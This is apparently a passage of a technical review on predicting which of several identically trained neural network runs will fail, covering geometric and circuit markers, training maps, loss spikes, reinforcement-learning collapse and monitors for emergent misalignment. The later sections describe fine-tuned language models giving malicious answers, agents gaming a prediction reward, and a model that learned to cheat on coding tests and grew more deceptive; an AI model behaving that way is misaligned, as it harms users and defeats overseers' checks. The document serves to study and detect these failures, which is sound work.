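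PR = (λ₁ + λ₂ + …)² / (λ₁² + λ₂² + …)

Here the λs are the variances along the cloud's main perpendicular directions. Four equal variances give a participation ratio of 4. Variances of 10, 1 and 1 give 144/102, or about 1.4, because most of the variance lies along one direction.

The paper's preferred markers, effective dimension and effective utility, also take into account how easily a flat boundary can separate the classes. Suppose someone projects the clouds onto a random space with fewer dimensions. With enough dimensions, a flat boundary will usually still separate the classes, but with too few the clouds will overlap. The critical number, N, is the smallest number of dimensions at which separation succeeds at least half the time. It depends on three properties of the clouds:

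N = P × D / (Ψ × (1 + 1/R²))

P is the number of classes. D is the effective dimension, roughly the number of directions in which the clouds vary. R is the effective radius, which measures how widely a cloud spreads relative to the size of its average activation. Ψ is the effective utility, which lies between 0 and 1 and falls when a network compresses its classes without making them easier to separate. Unlike the participation ratio, D, R and Ψ give more weight to the points that matter most for drawing the boundary.

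The older of two published versions of the image classifier MobileNet has an effective dimension of 13.07 and a utility of 0.956, while the newer has 10.06 and 0.924. If both had a radius of 1, the critical number for two classes would be 13.7 for the older and 10.9 for the newer. The newer version's classes would then be easier to separate, which fits its higher accuracy on ImageNet.

The paper treats low dimension and low utility as warning signs because a network with very compact classes may have kept only the few features that its training classes require. It would then be of little use for other classes. The researchers call this overspecialisation and acknowledge that the theory behind it needs strengthening.

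### What the geometric markers predicted

To find out which markers work, the researchers trained five architectures on CIFAR-10 with every combination of four learning rates, four strengths of weight decay, three seeds and two optimisers (rules for updating the weights), for a total of 480 runs. Every network was more than 99 per cent accurate on its training images and between 88 and 95 per cent on the test images.

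For the main OOD test, the researchers froze each network and trained only a new final layer to recognise the classes in CIFAR-100, none of which are in CIFAR-10. This method, called linear probing, measures how useful the network's existing features are for the new task. Participation ratio, effective dimension and utility all predicted the result well across architectures, and the findings held when the new classes came from ImageNet. ID accuracy and simple statistics, such as the share of active neurons, correlated weakly and inconsistently with the result. The geometric markers worked similarly well when the researchers computed them from the training images, so they do not require held-out data.

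A hidden failure is different because the model keeps its original task but meets new kinds of input, and nobody retrains its final layer. The paper's test on damaged CIFAR-10 pictures is much closer to this, and the geometric markers lost their advantage there. ID accuracy was usually the best predictor, and the geometric patterns varied with the type of damage.

This seems to contradict D'Amour and colleagues, who found that ID accuracy didn't predict how well ResNet-50 siblings handled damaged ImageNet pictures. The results probably differ because the CIFAR-10 networks were trained with a range of settings, and their ID accuracies spanned seven percentage points. CIFAR-10 siblings usually vary by a few tenths of a point, and much of that is noise. ID accuracy can therefore separate good settings from bad ones but still be useless for choosing among siblings.

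The markers are also useful only for some comparisons. An untrained network has a very high effective dimension but generalises poorly, so a higher value is a good sign only among networks that have already learned the task about equally well, as siblings usually have.

Even then, two siblings with identical geometry can behave differently. In the two-cue model, the activations of siblings A and B on training data are mirror images, so any marker that depends only on distances and angles has the same value for both. CKA cannot distinguish them for the same reason.

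### Choosing between two published versions

The researchers then tried their markers on models that other people had trained. PyTorch, a widely used software library, offers an older and a newer set of trained weights for many image architectures. The newer weights are more accurate on ImageNet. To find out which set would be better for other tasks, the researchers used linear probing on nine datasets, including flowers, cars, aircraft and skin lesions.

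The paper predicted that one version would do better than the other if both its effective dimension and its utility were clearly higher. Of the 20 architectures examined, 14 appear in the results with a clear prediction, giving 14 × 9 = 126 predictions. Ninety-two of these (73 per cent) were right. The paper reports that choosing the version with the higher ImageNet accuracy was right 37 per cent of the time.

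That comparison overstates how well the markers perform. A rule that is right only 37 per cent of the time is still informative, because the opposite rule would be right about 63 per cent of the time. The 37 per cent figure also appears to cover all 20 architectures, since it equals 67 out of 180. The paper's listed accuracies for the 14 architectures allow a fairer comparison on the same 126 forecasts.

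| Rule | Correct forecasts out of 126 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the version with higher effective dimension and utility | 92 | 73% |
| Always choose the older version | 85 | 67% |
| Always choose the version with higher ImageNet accuracy | 40 | 32% |

The markers therefore produced only seven more correct forecasts than a rule that doesn't use the networks' internals. All seven come from WideResNet, the only architecture for which the markers favoured the newer weights. For that architecture, the forecasts were correct on eight of the nine datasets.

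The newer weights also did better on most datasets for two other architectures, both large vision transformers, and the markers missed both. Picking one of the 14 architectures at random would give a 3 in 14 chance, about 21 per cent, of finding one where the newer weights did better on most datasets. One success is therefore weak evidence that the markers provide any information beyond which version is older.

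The choice may also matter less than these results suggest. When the researchers fine-tuned whole networks on flowers and cars instead of training only a final layer, the two versions eventually performed about equally well, although the older one sometimes learned faster at first.

### Scores from the circuits of vision transformers

*Inside-Out* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2026) looks for failure markers in a vision transformer's circuits, treating each circuit as a graph of the causal influences between the model's internal representations. It derives one score for choosing a model before deployment and another for monitoring a model afterwards.

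The score for choosing a model is Dependency Depth Bias, which concerns how a circuit's dependencies are distributed across the network's depth. It requires images from the setting where the model will be used, but not their labels.

The score for monitoring is the Circuit Shift Score, which measures how far a model's circuit on new data is from its circuit on ID data. One version lists the strengths of all the connections in each circuit, as vectors e₁ and e₂, and computes

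distance = 1 − (e₁ · e₂) / (‖e₁‖ × ‖e₂‖)

Suppose a circuit's three connections have strengths of 3, 4 and 0 on ID data and 3, 0 and 4 on new data. The dot product is 9 and both vectors have length 5, so the distance is 1 − 9/25 = 0.64. Another version keeps only the strongest connections and measures how few of them the two circuits share. Peng and colleagues decide what distance should trigger an alarm by calibrating the score on pictures artificially altered with fog, blur, cartoon effects and the like.

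The Circuit Shift Score compares a model with itself, so it was not designed to choose between siblings. A developer could compute it for every sibling once new inputs arrive and distrust the ones whose circuits change most. But both scores need OOD inputs, so their success would not support premise 2, which requires a trace detectable in ID data.

Peng and colleagues report that, compared with existing methods, Dependency Depth Bias improved the correlation with OOD performance by an average of 13.4 per cent and the Circuit Shift Score improved it by 34.1 per cent. However, detailed results in the supplement to *Inside-Out* show that plain ID accuracy did almost as well as Dependency Depth Bias on PACS, a set of photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches of the same seven classes. Averaged over the 12 ways to train on one style and test on another, the best version of Dependency Depth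 Bias had a rank correlation of 0.90 with OOD accuracy, while ID accuracy and the other two versions of the score each had 0.88.

The score's advantage over ID accuracy is larger when the comparison takes into account the size of the differences between models as well as their order, although only the order matters for choosing the best model. A straight-line fit using the best version of the score explained an average of 86 per cent of the variance in OOD accuracy, compared with 77 per cent for a fit using ID accuracy.

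Simple differences in training could explain much of the success of both predictors. The zoo includes transformers that started from random weights and from five kinds of pre-training, with several learning rates, batch sizes and strengths of weight decay. On PACS, average OOD accuracy was 20 per cent for models that started from random weights and 69.5 per cent for those that started from OpenAI's CLIP, a model trained on images and their captions. A score that only detected good pre-training would therefore rank these models fairly well, but it would not distinguish between siblings, which share a pre-training procedure.

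Circuit scores also depend on the method used to extract the circuit. The supplement compares several methods by how far their circuits' behaviour departs from the full model's, where 0 is ideal. On ImageNet, the methods scored between 0.10 and 0.59, compared with 0.73 for random circuits. The best method on ImageNet was not the best for the same architecture on coloured digits.

Another score, for inputs made of separate parts, is modularity, which Bukkapatnam and Karuturi use in *Circuit Modularity Predicts Compositional Generalization* to measure how consistently a network's internal representations respond when one part of the input changes. They prove that if a network's modularity on its training data is at least M₀, its loss on new combinations of familiar parts is at most its ordinary loss on held-out data, plus some statistical error, plus a term proportional to 1 − M₀. That term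 is twice as large for a sibling with a modularity of 0.90 as for one with 0.95, but the sibling with the higher limit could still do better.

### Comparing circuits across picture styles

Unlike Dependency Depth Bias, the Circuit Alignment Score of Banerjee and colleagues needs no data from the new setting. It compares the circuits a model uses for each style in its training data. Banerjee and colleagues assume that a model that computes its answers the same way for photographs and paintings will probably do so for sketches too.

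To extract the circuit for a class, Banerjee and colleagues freeze networks already trained on ImageNet, then train small added modules and a new final layer. They switch off one unit at a time and keep the units that most affect the output for the class. They then switch off each of these units again and record which units at the next stage change. The largest changes become the circuit's connections. Banerjee and colleagues describe the score as a prediction from weights alone, but this procedure also requires labelled pictures from every training style.

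Let S_ij be the similarity, from 0 to 1, between the circuit for class i in one style and the circuit for class j in another. With c classes, the score is

CAS = (1/c) × (sum of all S_ii) − (1/(c(c − 1))) × (sum of all S_ij with i ≠ j)

In this invented example, the rows are circuits for photographs and the columns are circuits for paintings.

| | Dog | Horse | Guitar |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Dog** | 0.8 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
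| **Horse** | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.0 |
| **Guitar** | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.9 |

The average on the diagonal is 0.8 and the average elsewhere is 1.2/6 = 0.2, so the score is 0.6. The table is more informative than the score because the two entries of 0.5 suggest that the model handles dogs and horses similarly and may confuse them in a new style. A model with 0.6 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere would have the same score but a different weakness. Its classes would stay distinct, but each class's circuit would change between styles.

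Banerjee and colleagues tested 48 models on PACS and on two harder collections, Office-Home (65 classes) and DomainNet (345 classes). The table gives the rank correlation between each predictor and OOD accuracy.

| Predictor | PACS | Office-Home | DomainNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circuit Alignment Score | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Validation accuracy on the training styles | 0.73 | 0.68 | 0.62 |
| CKA | 0.58 | 0.53 | 0.47 |
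| Sharpness | 0.14 | 0.14 | 0.13 |

In practice, the Circuit Alignment Score may offer only a modest gain over validation accuracy. With cartoons as the new style, a developer who tested models in order of their score would find the best one within the first five, compared with seven if they tested in order of validation accuracy.

Banerjee and colleagues usefully measured a baseline difference by repeatedly extracting circuits from different samples of pictures in the same style. On PACS, these circuits differed by an average of 0.096, while circuits from different styles differed by 0.501, so the differences between styles are much larger than the instability of the extraction method. Comparing siblings would also require knowing how much the score varies among healthy ones, which the study does not measure.

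### How far to trust the circuit alignment results

The score is much less useful when the training data cover only one style. It can then be based only on comparing a model's circuits with others from the same style. Its rank correlation with OOD accuracy fell to between 0.39 and 0.52, depending on the dataset and the similarity measure. Many developers have no natural way to divide their training data into styles.

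Siblings make this problem worse. Banerjee and colleagues prove an upper limit on the chance that the score ranks two models in the wrong order, relative to their average scores over all possible styles:

chance of wrong order ≤ σ² / (M × m²)

M is the number of styles in the sample, m is the average difference between the two models' scores, and σ is the standard deviation of that difference across styles. If σ is 0.1 and the models' scores differ by 0.1 on average, ten styles are enough to guarantee an error rate of at most 10 per cent. If the scores differ by only 0.02 on average, the same guarantee requires 250 styles. Fewer might be enough in practice, because this kind of limit is usually loose, but PACS has only four styles.

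The researchers recognise this but argue that developers usually want to know which training objective to use, not "which seed within an objective". For diagnosing siblings, however, the seed is the only choice left.

Even a correct ranking by average score would match the ranking by OOD accuracy only if the two measures always rise together. The researchers assume they do, but acknowledge that this is only approximately true and that most exceptions occur among models with similar OOD accuracy.

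The comparison with CKA is hard to interpret. The main text describes applying CKA to numerical summaries of the circuit graphs, while the appendix describes applying it to ordinary activations. Either way, it compares one model across styles rather than two models on the same inputs. The usual formula also requires paired examples, but photographs and sketches have no natural pairing. The 0.58 is therefore weak evidence of how well CKA works for comparing siblings.

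The paper also gives two accounts of where its OOD accuracies came from. According to a footnote, they come from the repository of DomainBed, a public benchmark. According to the main text, the researchers trained each model on three styles and tested it on the fourth. If the accuracies came from the repository, they might belong to different training runs from the ones whose circuits the researchers scored. The source of the accuracies needs checking before anyone relies on the exact correlations.

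The correlation also depends on how many units per layer the circuits include. On PACS it was 0.71 with 5 units, 0.88 with 30 and 0.83 with 164. The number chosen for each dataset was the one that gave the highest correlation, and a developer without OOD results couldn't identify it that way. Circuits of about the same size were also the smallest that kept most of the model's accuracy, which gives these choices some independent support.

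### When a marker only detects the training settings

Banerjee and colleagues fixed every seed at 42 so that differences between circuits would come from the pictures rather than chance in training. This made sense for their purpose, but it means the 48 models differ only in architecture and settings, so none are siblings.

The models clustered by training objective. Models trained in the ordinary way had low scores and low OOD accuracy. Those trained with invariant risk minimisation, which favours features whose relation to the answer stays the same across styles, were high on both. Models trained with the other two objectives fell in between.

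Group differences like these can produce a very high correlation on their own. If the four groups of 12 models did not overlap at all in OOD accuracy, a ranking based only on training objective, with models that share an objective tied, could achieve a rank correlation of 0.97. The real groups may overlap, so this figure is a ceiling, but a correlation of 0.88 could still arise without any ability to rank models within a group.

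Banerjee and colleagues partly address this concern. The correlations were between 0.89 and 0.96 when they held the training objective fixed and ranked architectures, and between 0.91 and 0.95 when they held the architecture fixed and ranked the other settings. The score therefore reflects more than the training objective, but some setting still varied in each comparison. On DomainNet's quick hand drawings, models trained with invariant risk minimisation had similar scores but differed by up to 15 points in OOD accuracy. The researchers suggest that variation between seeds may have contributed. If so, the score missed the kind of difference that matters among siblings, but the seeds were fixed, which makes this explanation doubtful.

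A marker can even point in the wrong direction within every family. In this invented example, two families have three siblings each.

| Family | Sibling | Marker | OOD accuracy, % |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low learning rate | 1 | 9 | 52 |
| Low learning rate | 2 | 10 | 51 |
| Low learning rate | 3 | 11 | 50 |
| High learning rate | 1 | 14 | 62 |
| High learning rate | 2 | 15 | 61 |
| High learning rate | 3 | 16 | 60 |

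Across all six models, the correlation between the marker and OOD accuracy is 0.89, and a developer who used the marker to choose a learning rate would correctly choose the high one. But within each family the correlation is −1, so using the marker to choose a sibling would pick the worst one in both families.

In the parentheses experiment, the training settings alone were the best predictor across all the models but were nearly useless among models that shared new settings. Real markers may not perform this badly.

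The geometric markers would be the easiest to check, because the CIFAR-10 experiment already has three seeds for each combination of settings. The reported correlations mix differences between seeds with differences between settings, but anyone with the results could separate the two. They would subtract each family's average marker and average OOD accuracy from the values for its three siblings, then correlate the remainders across all families. With 480 models in 160 families, this would have a good chance of detecting a correlation among siblings as small as about 0.16. The damaged pictures would be the most relevant test, because they change the inputs but keep the same classes.

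## Signs of a bad run during training

A sign of failure that appeared during training would be more useful than one found in a finished model, because a developer could stop or repair the run instead of wasting the remaining compute. Training leaves a long record of each sibling, including its loss, its gradients (the slopes used to update the weights) and its saved checkpoints. Proposed signs are easier to test on visible failures, because the record shows when the trouble began and whether the sign appeared before it.

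### Fifty Pythia runs and two outliers

The 50 language models that van der Wal and colleagues studied have 14 to 410 million parameters, and each trained for 143,000 steps. To measure how far siblings agree, the researchers compared their answers to multiple-choice questions using Cohen's kappa, which allows for agreement by chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

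Healthy siblings often disagree, so disagreement alone is not a sign of a bad run. Agreement between the Pythia siblings peaked at a κ of about 0.7 after 1,000 steps, perhaps because all the models began with the same wrong answers, and stayed near 0.5 from about step 10,000 to the end of training. On questions with four options, where chance agreement is 25 per cent, a κ of 0.5 means that two siblings choose the same option 62.5 per cent of the time ((0.625 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.5).

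The two outliers were seeds 3 and 4 of the largest model. Van der Wal and colleagues counted a run as an outlier if its final accuracy on a task was more than two standard deviations from the average of the ten sibling runs. This rule can miss bad runs because a bad run also inflates the standard deviation. If two of the ten failed equally badly and the other eight scored alike, each bad run would be at most two standard deviations below average, and the rule would miss both. They also found the same two outliers by other methods.

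### How a training map works

One of those methods was the training map, which Hu, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Delays, Detours, and Forks in the Road*, introduced to describe how siblings' paths through training differ. It takes four steps:

1. Reduce each checkpoint to 14 statistics of its weights, such as their average size and their variance.
2. Fit a hidden Markov model to the sequences from all the siblings. This statistical model assumes that a run passes through a few hidden states, that each state has its own typical statistics, and that the chance of entering a state depends only on the current one.
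3. Label every checkpoint with its most likely state and draw the moves between states as a map.
4. Calculate the share of checkpoints that each run spends in each state, and use these shares to predict an outcome by linear regression.

Hu and colleagues trained 40 siblings on each of several tasks. In one, a small transformer learned to add two numbers and give the remainder after dividing by 113. Some siblings learned the general rule thousands of passes through the data earlier than others, and the map of training paths split at the start of training. The overall size of the weights first fell by 1.68 standard deviations on the fastest path, compared with only 0.59 or as much as 2.08 on slower paths.

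The forks depended on the training method as well as the task. Ordinary image classifiers all followed one path, but the paths forked when Hu and colleagues removed two components that stabilise training. Runs on the slow branch then needed about 7,260 steps to converge, compared with 3,530 on the fast branch. Stabilising the arithmetic model removed its forks and made it learn about 30 times faster.

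| Training set-up | Does the map fork? | Variance in convergence time explained (R²) |
|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic | Yes | 0.98 |
| Arithmetic, stabilised | No | 0.51 |
| Image classification (CIFAR-100) | No | 0.09 |
| Image classification, destabilised | Yes | 0.91 |

The regression uses the whole run, so these results are not forecasts, as Hu and colleagues say. A sibling that converges late spends more checkpoints in the states that come before convergence, so the share of checkpoints in those states partly reflects the delay it is meant to predict.

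### Whether the map gave a warning

For most of the Pythia runs, the map was a straight line through five states. The two outliers entered state 2 early and never reached state 3. Instead they went to state 4 and then jumped back to earlier states, and their accuracy dropped sharply at the same time.

The early entry into state 2 came long before the benchmark scores fell, but the backward jumps happened only when the scores fell. Van der Wal and colleagues compare the timing of the warning with the scores, not the loss spikes, so their account doesn't establish whether the map changed before the spikes.

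Even the earlier signal was visible only in hindsight, because the researchers fitted the map to complete runs. When they tried to predict final accuracy from partial runs, they needed at least 120,000 of the 143,000 steps (84 per cent). Early entry into state 2 may also be too common among healthy runs to be a useful warning. The eight healthy siblings of the same size entered it at step 35,000 on average, with a standard deviation of about 24,000 steps. For the next size down, the standard deviation was only 800 steps.

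With complete runs, the regression explained 99 per cent of the variance in accuracy among the 410-million-parameter siblings, but that figure depends mostly on one run. The paper lists one value per seed and calls these values regression coefficients, but they add up to zero and appear to be predicted scores. Seed 4 has −2.80, seed 3 has −0.57, and the others have between 0.29 and 0.49, so seed 4 alone accounts for about 82 per cent of the variation in these values. A regression on five state counts can also fit ten runs fairly well by chance. The counts always add up to the same total, so only four can vary freely, and four random numbers per run would explain about 44 per cent of the variance on average. The results for the smaller models, from 3 to 75 per cent, are hard to distinguish from chance.

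More promisingly, maps fitted to smaller models also picked out the two outliers. States learned from the models with 31, 70 and 160 million parameters explained at least 96 per cent of the variance among the largest models, but states from the 14-million-parameter model explained only 18 per cent. If the method worked on partial runs, a developer could therefore learn what a normal run looks like from small models, which take less compute to train.

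### Loss spikes and restarts

In large runs, a spike may come with very little warning. *K2-Horizon* (2026), a report on training a family of open language models with up to 375 billion parameters, finds that the size of the gradient gives warning of a spike only in the last ten steps before it. The Pythia checkpoints are mostly 1,000 steps apart, so a map built from them could not show such a signal.

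Developers often respond to a spike by going back to an earlier checkpoint. *COPUS* (2026) reports that the team training PaLM, a language model with 540 billion parameters, encountered about 20 spikes and restarted each time from about 100 steps earlier, skipping the batch of data that had triggered the spike. A restart creates something close to a pair of siblings, which share their weights up to the checkpoint and then see different data. If the new branch has no spike, the skipped data probably helped to cause the old one, but this does not show that the data alone were responsible. Developers could test that by giving the same batches to a model with different weights.

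*Every FLOP Counts* (2025) describes a procedure close to this test. When the developers detected a spike, they skipped the update and mixed the same examples randomly into later batches. Training improved, which suggests the examples were not harmful in themselves, although spreading them over many batches would also dilute any harm. The report attributes spikes to interactions between particular data and the state of the optimiser, which keeps running averages of past gradients.

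One way to test whether data is causing loss spikes is to remove the suspect data and see whether the spikes return. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (2026) skipped every batch whose loss was more than seven standard deviations from its recent level and restored an earlier optimiser state. This only delayed the spikes, so the paper attributes them to the weights and the optimiser. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), however, traces two spikes at the very start of training to abnormal text, such as a single token repeated throughout a sequence.

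*Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* (2026) shows how the weights alone can cause a loss spike, using the smallest model that can produce one. The model has two weights and the loss (w₁w₂ − 1)² / 2. The loss is lowest along a curved valley where w₁w₂ = 1, and the curvature across the valley is w₁² + w₂². When the step size times the curvature exceeds 2, each step overshoots the valley floor by more than the last.

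Suppose sibling A is at (1.1, 1) and sibling B is at (2.75, 0.4), and the step size is 0.5. The product of the coordinates is 1.1 for both, so both losses are 0.005. The step size times the curvature is 1.1 for A and 3.9 for B. A's loss falls almost to zero in one step. B's loss rises to 0.04, 0.32, 2.3 and 6.2 over four steps, then falls to 0.05 by the eighth step as B settles in a flatter part of the valley. This difference could be predicted from the initial curvature but not from the initial loss. *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* treats as an open question whether spikes in large runs have this cause.

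Restarts also leave some spikes out of the released model's checkpoint history. In the largest K2-Horizon model, 69 per cent of the spike episodes in the first phase of training and 35 per cent in the second were on branches that the developers later discarded. Anyone who studied only the checkpoints leading to the released model would underestimate how often such runs become unstable.

### Collapse in reinforcement learning

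In reinforcement learning, a model generates its own outputs and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. A run can collapse, meaning that its performance falls abruptly and often doesn't recover. In these runs, several signs seem to appear before performance visibly drops.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes a training run in which a language model learned to answer questions with a search tool. Between about steps 60 and 120, the run appeared to be improving because its reward kept rising. Its gradients were also stable, but the probability the model gave to correct answers was already falling. After step 120, that probability dropped sharply, the gradients exploded and the run collapsed.

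An agent's behaviour can also change before its reward falls. In *What Broke & Why* (2026), the number of turns an agent took per task rose sharply about fifteen training steps before its reward collapsed. The guide recommends saving a checkpoint and intervening when turns per task exceed about 1.5 times their usual level, but calls this threshold a rule of thumb.

*The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) tested its alarm more strictly. Its agents earned extra reward for accurate predictions, which they could get by behaving predictably instead of doing the task well. The alarm went off only when output had become less varied, prediction was near-perfect and episodes ran close to their maximum length. The researchers set the thresholds on four collapsed runs, then applied the rule unchanged to others. It caught all three further collapses, 73, 53 and 13 steps ahead, with at most one false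 alarm in eleven healthy runs. With so few collapses, this result is still compatible with a true detection rate as low as 29 per cent.

In the same study, the smallest model collapsed first, at step 30, followed by the largest at step 65 and the middle one at step 85. The researchers had predicted that weaker models would collapse earlier, which was wrong for the two larger models.

A measurement at the start of training may be too early to predict collapse. *Collective Dynamics of Self-Reinforcement* (2026) studies training in which a model's own majority answer is treated as correct. In collapsing runs, the reward rises to its maximum while accuracy falls to chance, because the network gives the same answer to every input. For one network, the predictor of collapse computed before training was 0.000, yet 17 of its 42 runs collapsed. One important reason for such errors was that the predictor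 was calculated as if examples influenced one another in a fixed way, but that influence changed as the network learned.

These alarms mostly compare a run with its own history, but setting their thresholds requires data from previous runs, including some that failed.

### Emergent misalignment

It is harder to tell when a hidden failure began in a fine-tuned language model, because neither the loss nor the score on the training task shows it. The best-studied example is emergent misalignment, which Betley and colleagues reported in 2025. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of insecure code and found that the model also gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. The effect largely disappeared when they presented the same code as material for a security course.

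How often a model misbehaves depends heavily on the test. Betley and colleagues found misaligned answers in 20 per cent of samples on eight questions they had selected, but in 6 per cent on a set of 48 chosen in advance. Researchers usually have another language model rate each answer, then apply a threshold to the ratings. In *Not All Misalignment Is Alike*, Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues (2026) report that models with similar overall rates can misbehave in very different ways. Two siblings with the same rate could therefore still present different risks.

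The clearest evidence on seeds comes from Schreiber and Goldstein's *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026). They reproduced the effect in GPT-4o, then fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure and on secure code with two seeds each. Each model completed 240 neutral sentence openings three times, and a judge scored the results from 0 to 10. The table shows how much lower the average score was after training on insecure code than on secure code. A dagger (†) marks a statistically significant result.

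| Model | Seed 100 | Seed 200 |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 3.06† | 4.42† |
| Qwen3-235B | 1.02† | 1.21† |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 0.99 | 2.06† |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 1.34 | 2.29† |
| Qwen3-30B-Base | 0.34 | 1.00† |

The other seven models showed no significant effect with either seed. Three models had a significant effect with only one seed, but this is weak evidence that they fail with one seed and not the other. A significant result and a non-significant one need not differ significantly from each other, and in all three models the effect pointed the same way with both seeds. Seed 200 also gave the larger effect in all five models. If which seed gave the larger effect were random in each model, the same seed would do so in all five only one time in 16. This may be chance, or seed 200 may have put the examples in an order that made misalignment more likely.

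Misalignment usually appeared late, after the model had learned most of the task. At the last checkpoint without a significant misalignment effect, the affected runs had gained an average of 93 per cent of their final skill at writing insecure code. But the safe stopping point varied by seed. For Qwen3-235B, which trained for about 40 steps, it was step 24 with one seed and step 12 with the other, so a stopping point chosen from the first run would have been too late for the second.

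Emergent misalignment may be more of a structural failure than an underspecified one, since every sibling trains on bad examples. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) varied the learning schedule to look for other solutions, but found no strong run that was better aligned overall at a similar or lower training loss. If there is a separate good basin, like those that trapped the fine-tuned BERTs, their search did not reach it. Comparing siblings would then show how much worse some fail than others, but might not find a healthy one.

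### Whether separate fine-tunes share a direction

An internal sign shared by misaligned models would help with premise 4, because it would show which of two siblings to distrust. In 2025, Soligo and colleagues looked for one by taking differences between average activations, which gives a direction in activation space associated with misaligned behaviour. They fine-tuned models on different harmful datasets and found similar directions, with cosine similarities mostly above 0.8.

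In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) found that three fine-tunes of Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct, trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice and dangerous sports advice, shared a direction with a similarity of 0.90, compared with 0.11 for a chance baseline. Nadaf also found a small set of directions in the original model that separated a reckless speaker from a careful one. Removing these directions from the activations throughout fine-tuning reduced misaligned answers from 27.7 per cent to zero, while removing random directions had no effect. The intervention also stopped the model from learning the narrow behaviour in the training data, so it did not isolate the broad misbehaviour.

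The shared direction does not extend to every dataset. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (Li, Dai et al., 2026) compared fine-tunes of Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct. The table gives the average cosine similarity across layers.

| Model | Pair of training datasets | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| Olmo | Medical and financial advice | 0.77 |
| Olmo | Medical advice and insecure code | −0.04 |
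| Olmo | Financial advice and insecure code | 0.18 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and odd aesthetic preferences | 0.80 |
| Qwen | Medical advice and the same advice written as code | 0.46 |

The format of the data matters, since rewriting the same medical advice as code lowered the similarity. Removing the wrong direction can also make a model more misaligned, as happened when Li, Dai and colleagues removed the insecure-code direction from the model trained on medical advice.

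All these comparisons are between models fine-tuned from one parent on different data, so they do not measure how much the direction varies by seed. Siblings fine-tuned on the same data should have at least as much in common. The activations of siblings trained from scratch can differ by a rotation, so they would need to be aligned before being compared.

### Whether internal features rise first

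In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI found features that seemed to change before behavioural tests showed misalignment. They trained a sparse autoencoder on GPT-4o's activations and looked for features that became more active after harmful fine-tuning. They then strengthened or weakened each of these features and measured the effect on misalignment. They called the most influential one the "toxic persona" feature because it normally responds to quotations from morally questionable characters. The change in its activity perfectly separated the aligned from the misaligned models they examined.

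They also fine-tuned models on mixtures of good and bad examples, with 6,000 examples in each. The toxic persona feature rose substantially when only 5 per cent of the examples were bad, while the misalignment score was still zero. Misalignment appeared at 25 per cent bad examples for health advice and 75 per cent for code.

The feature therefore responded to a smaller share of bad data, but the experiment does not show that it responds earlier in a run, because each point is a separately fine-tuned model and the researchers did not follow one run until it became misaligned. The models with 5 per cent bad data might also have been harmless, in which case an alarm would have been false. However, the feature did rise in another model that scored zero on the main test but had learned to cheat on coding problems and had become more deceptive, so it can detect some problems that the test misses.

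Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their case was easy because they already knew which misbehaviour to look for, could elicit it readily, and compared models before and after a short fine-tuning. A rise in one feature is also only part of the change. OpenAI's *Helpful assistant features suppress emergent misalignment* reports that some other features become less active, and that reactivating them can realign the models.

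### Following one run through its checkpoints

Nghiem, Ho and colleagues (2026), in *Trait-space Monitoring for Emergent Misalignment During Supervised Finetuning*, did measure timing within runs. Before fine-tuning a model, they found seven directions in its activations for traits such as honesty, harmlessness and power-seeking. Every ten training steps, they ran 115 neutral prompts through the model, averaged its activations and calculated how far it had moved along each direction:

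change in trait = (current average activation − original average activation) · trait direction

The monitor used a separate predictor for each model to estimate the misalignment rate from the seven changes, and it raised an alarm when the estimate exceeded 6 per cent. The researchers fitted these predictors on four datasets and tested them on three others, using four language models and three seeds, for a total of 36 runs and 468 checkpoints. The monitor missed 1.8 per cent of the dangerous checkpoints and raised false alarms on 2.0 per cent of the safe ones.

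In 20 of the 24 runs that became dangerous, the monitor raised an alarm before or just as the measured misalignment rate crossed 6 per cent. Because that count combines the two cases, it does not show how often the monitor gave advance warning. The monitor's clearer advantage is that reading activations takes less compute than generating many answers and having another model judge them. This supports the weaker form of premise 5, that an internal check can find failures with less compute than direct testing, once the runs needed to fit the predictor have been completed.

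The test also did not compare siblings. One of the three test datasets did not cause misalignment in these models. The other two account for exactly 24 runs, so apparently every sibling trained on them became dangerous. A monitor could therefore do well by recognising the dataset and how long the model had trained on it, even if it could not tell a good sibling from a bad one.

The size of an internal change was not a reliable sign of a bad run by itself. Two runs of a Llama model moved equally far along the main direction of change, but one gave misaligned answers 4.0 per cent of the time and the other 29.2 per cent. The monitor could distinguish them only by the pattern across all seven traits.

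Simpler signals have been less dependable. Arnold and Lörch (2025) found that the size of the gradient peaked well before the change in behaviour, and *Phase Transitions in Driven Informational Systems* (2026) describes this peak as an early warning. In *An Emergent Mirage*, Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026) looked for similar signals while fine-tuning one model on bad financial advice, then good advice, then bad again. They found no clear peak in the gradient within a phase, apart from one spike they considered spurious.

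They also tracked the direction in which the fine-tuned weights were moving. It turned abruptly around step 200 of the first phase but not in the later phases, even though the model's behaviour changed sharply when the second began. That change in behaviour was partly an artefact of answer length. The good answers were much longer than the bad ones, and the rapid return to good behaviour largely disappeared when Rao and colleagues made the lengths similar. An internal signal could track a superficial difference like length just as easily as misalignment.

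The original model's activations can also help predict, before fine-tuning begins, which prompts will draw harmful answers. Li, Dai and colleagues measured how close each of 822 test prompts was to the training data in these activations. Closer prompts tended to draw more harmful answers from the fine-tuned model, with an average rank correlation of −0.73 between distance and harmfulness across 12 combinations of model and dataset. The measure can suggest which prompts to try first on each sibling, but it cannot predict which sibling will be worst, because siblings fine-tuned from one parent on the same data all have the same distances.

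## Deciding which run to deploy

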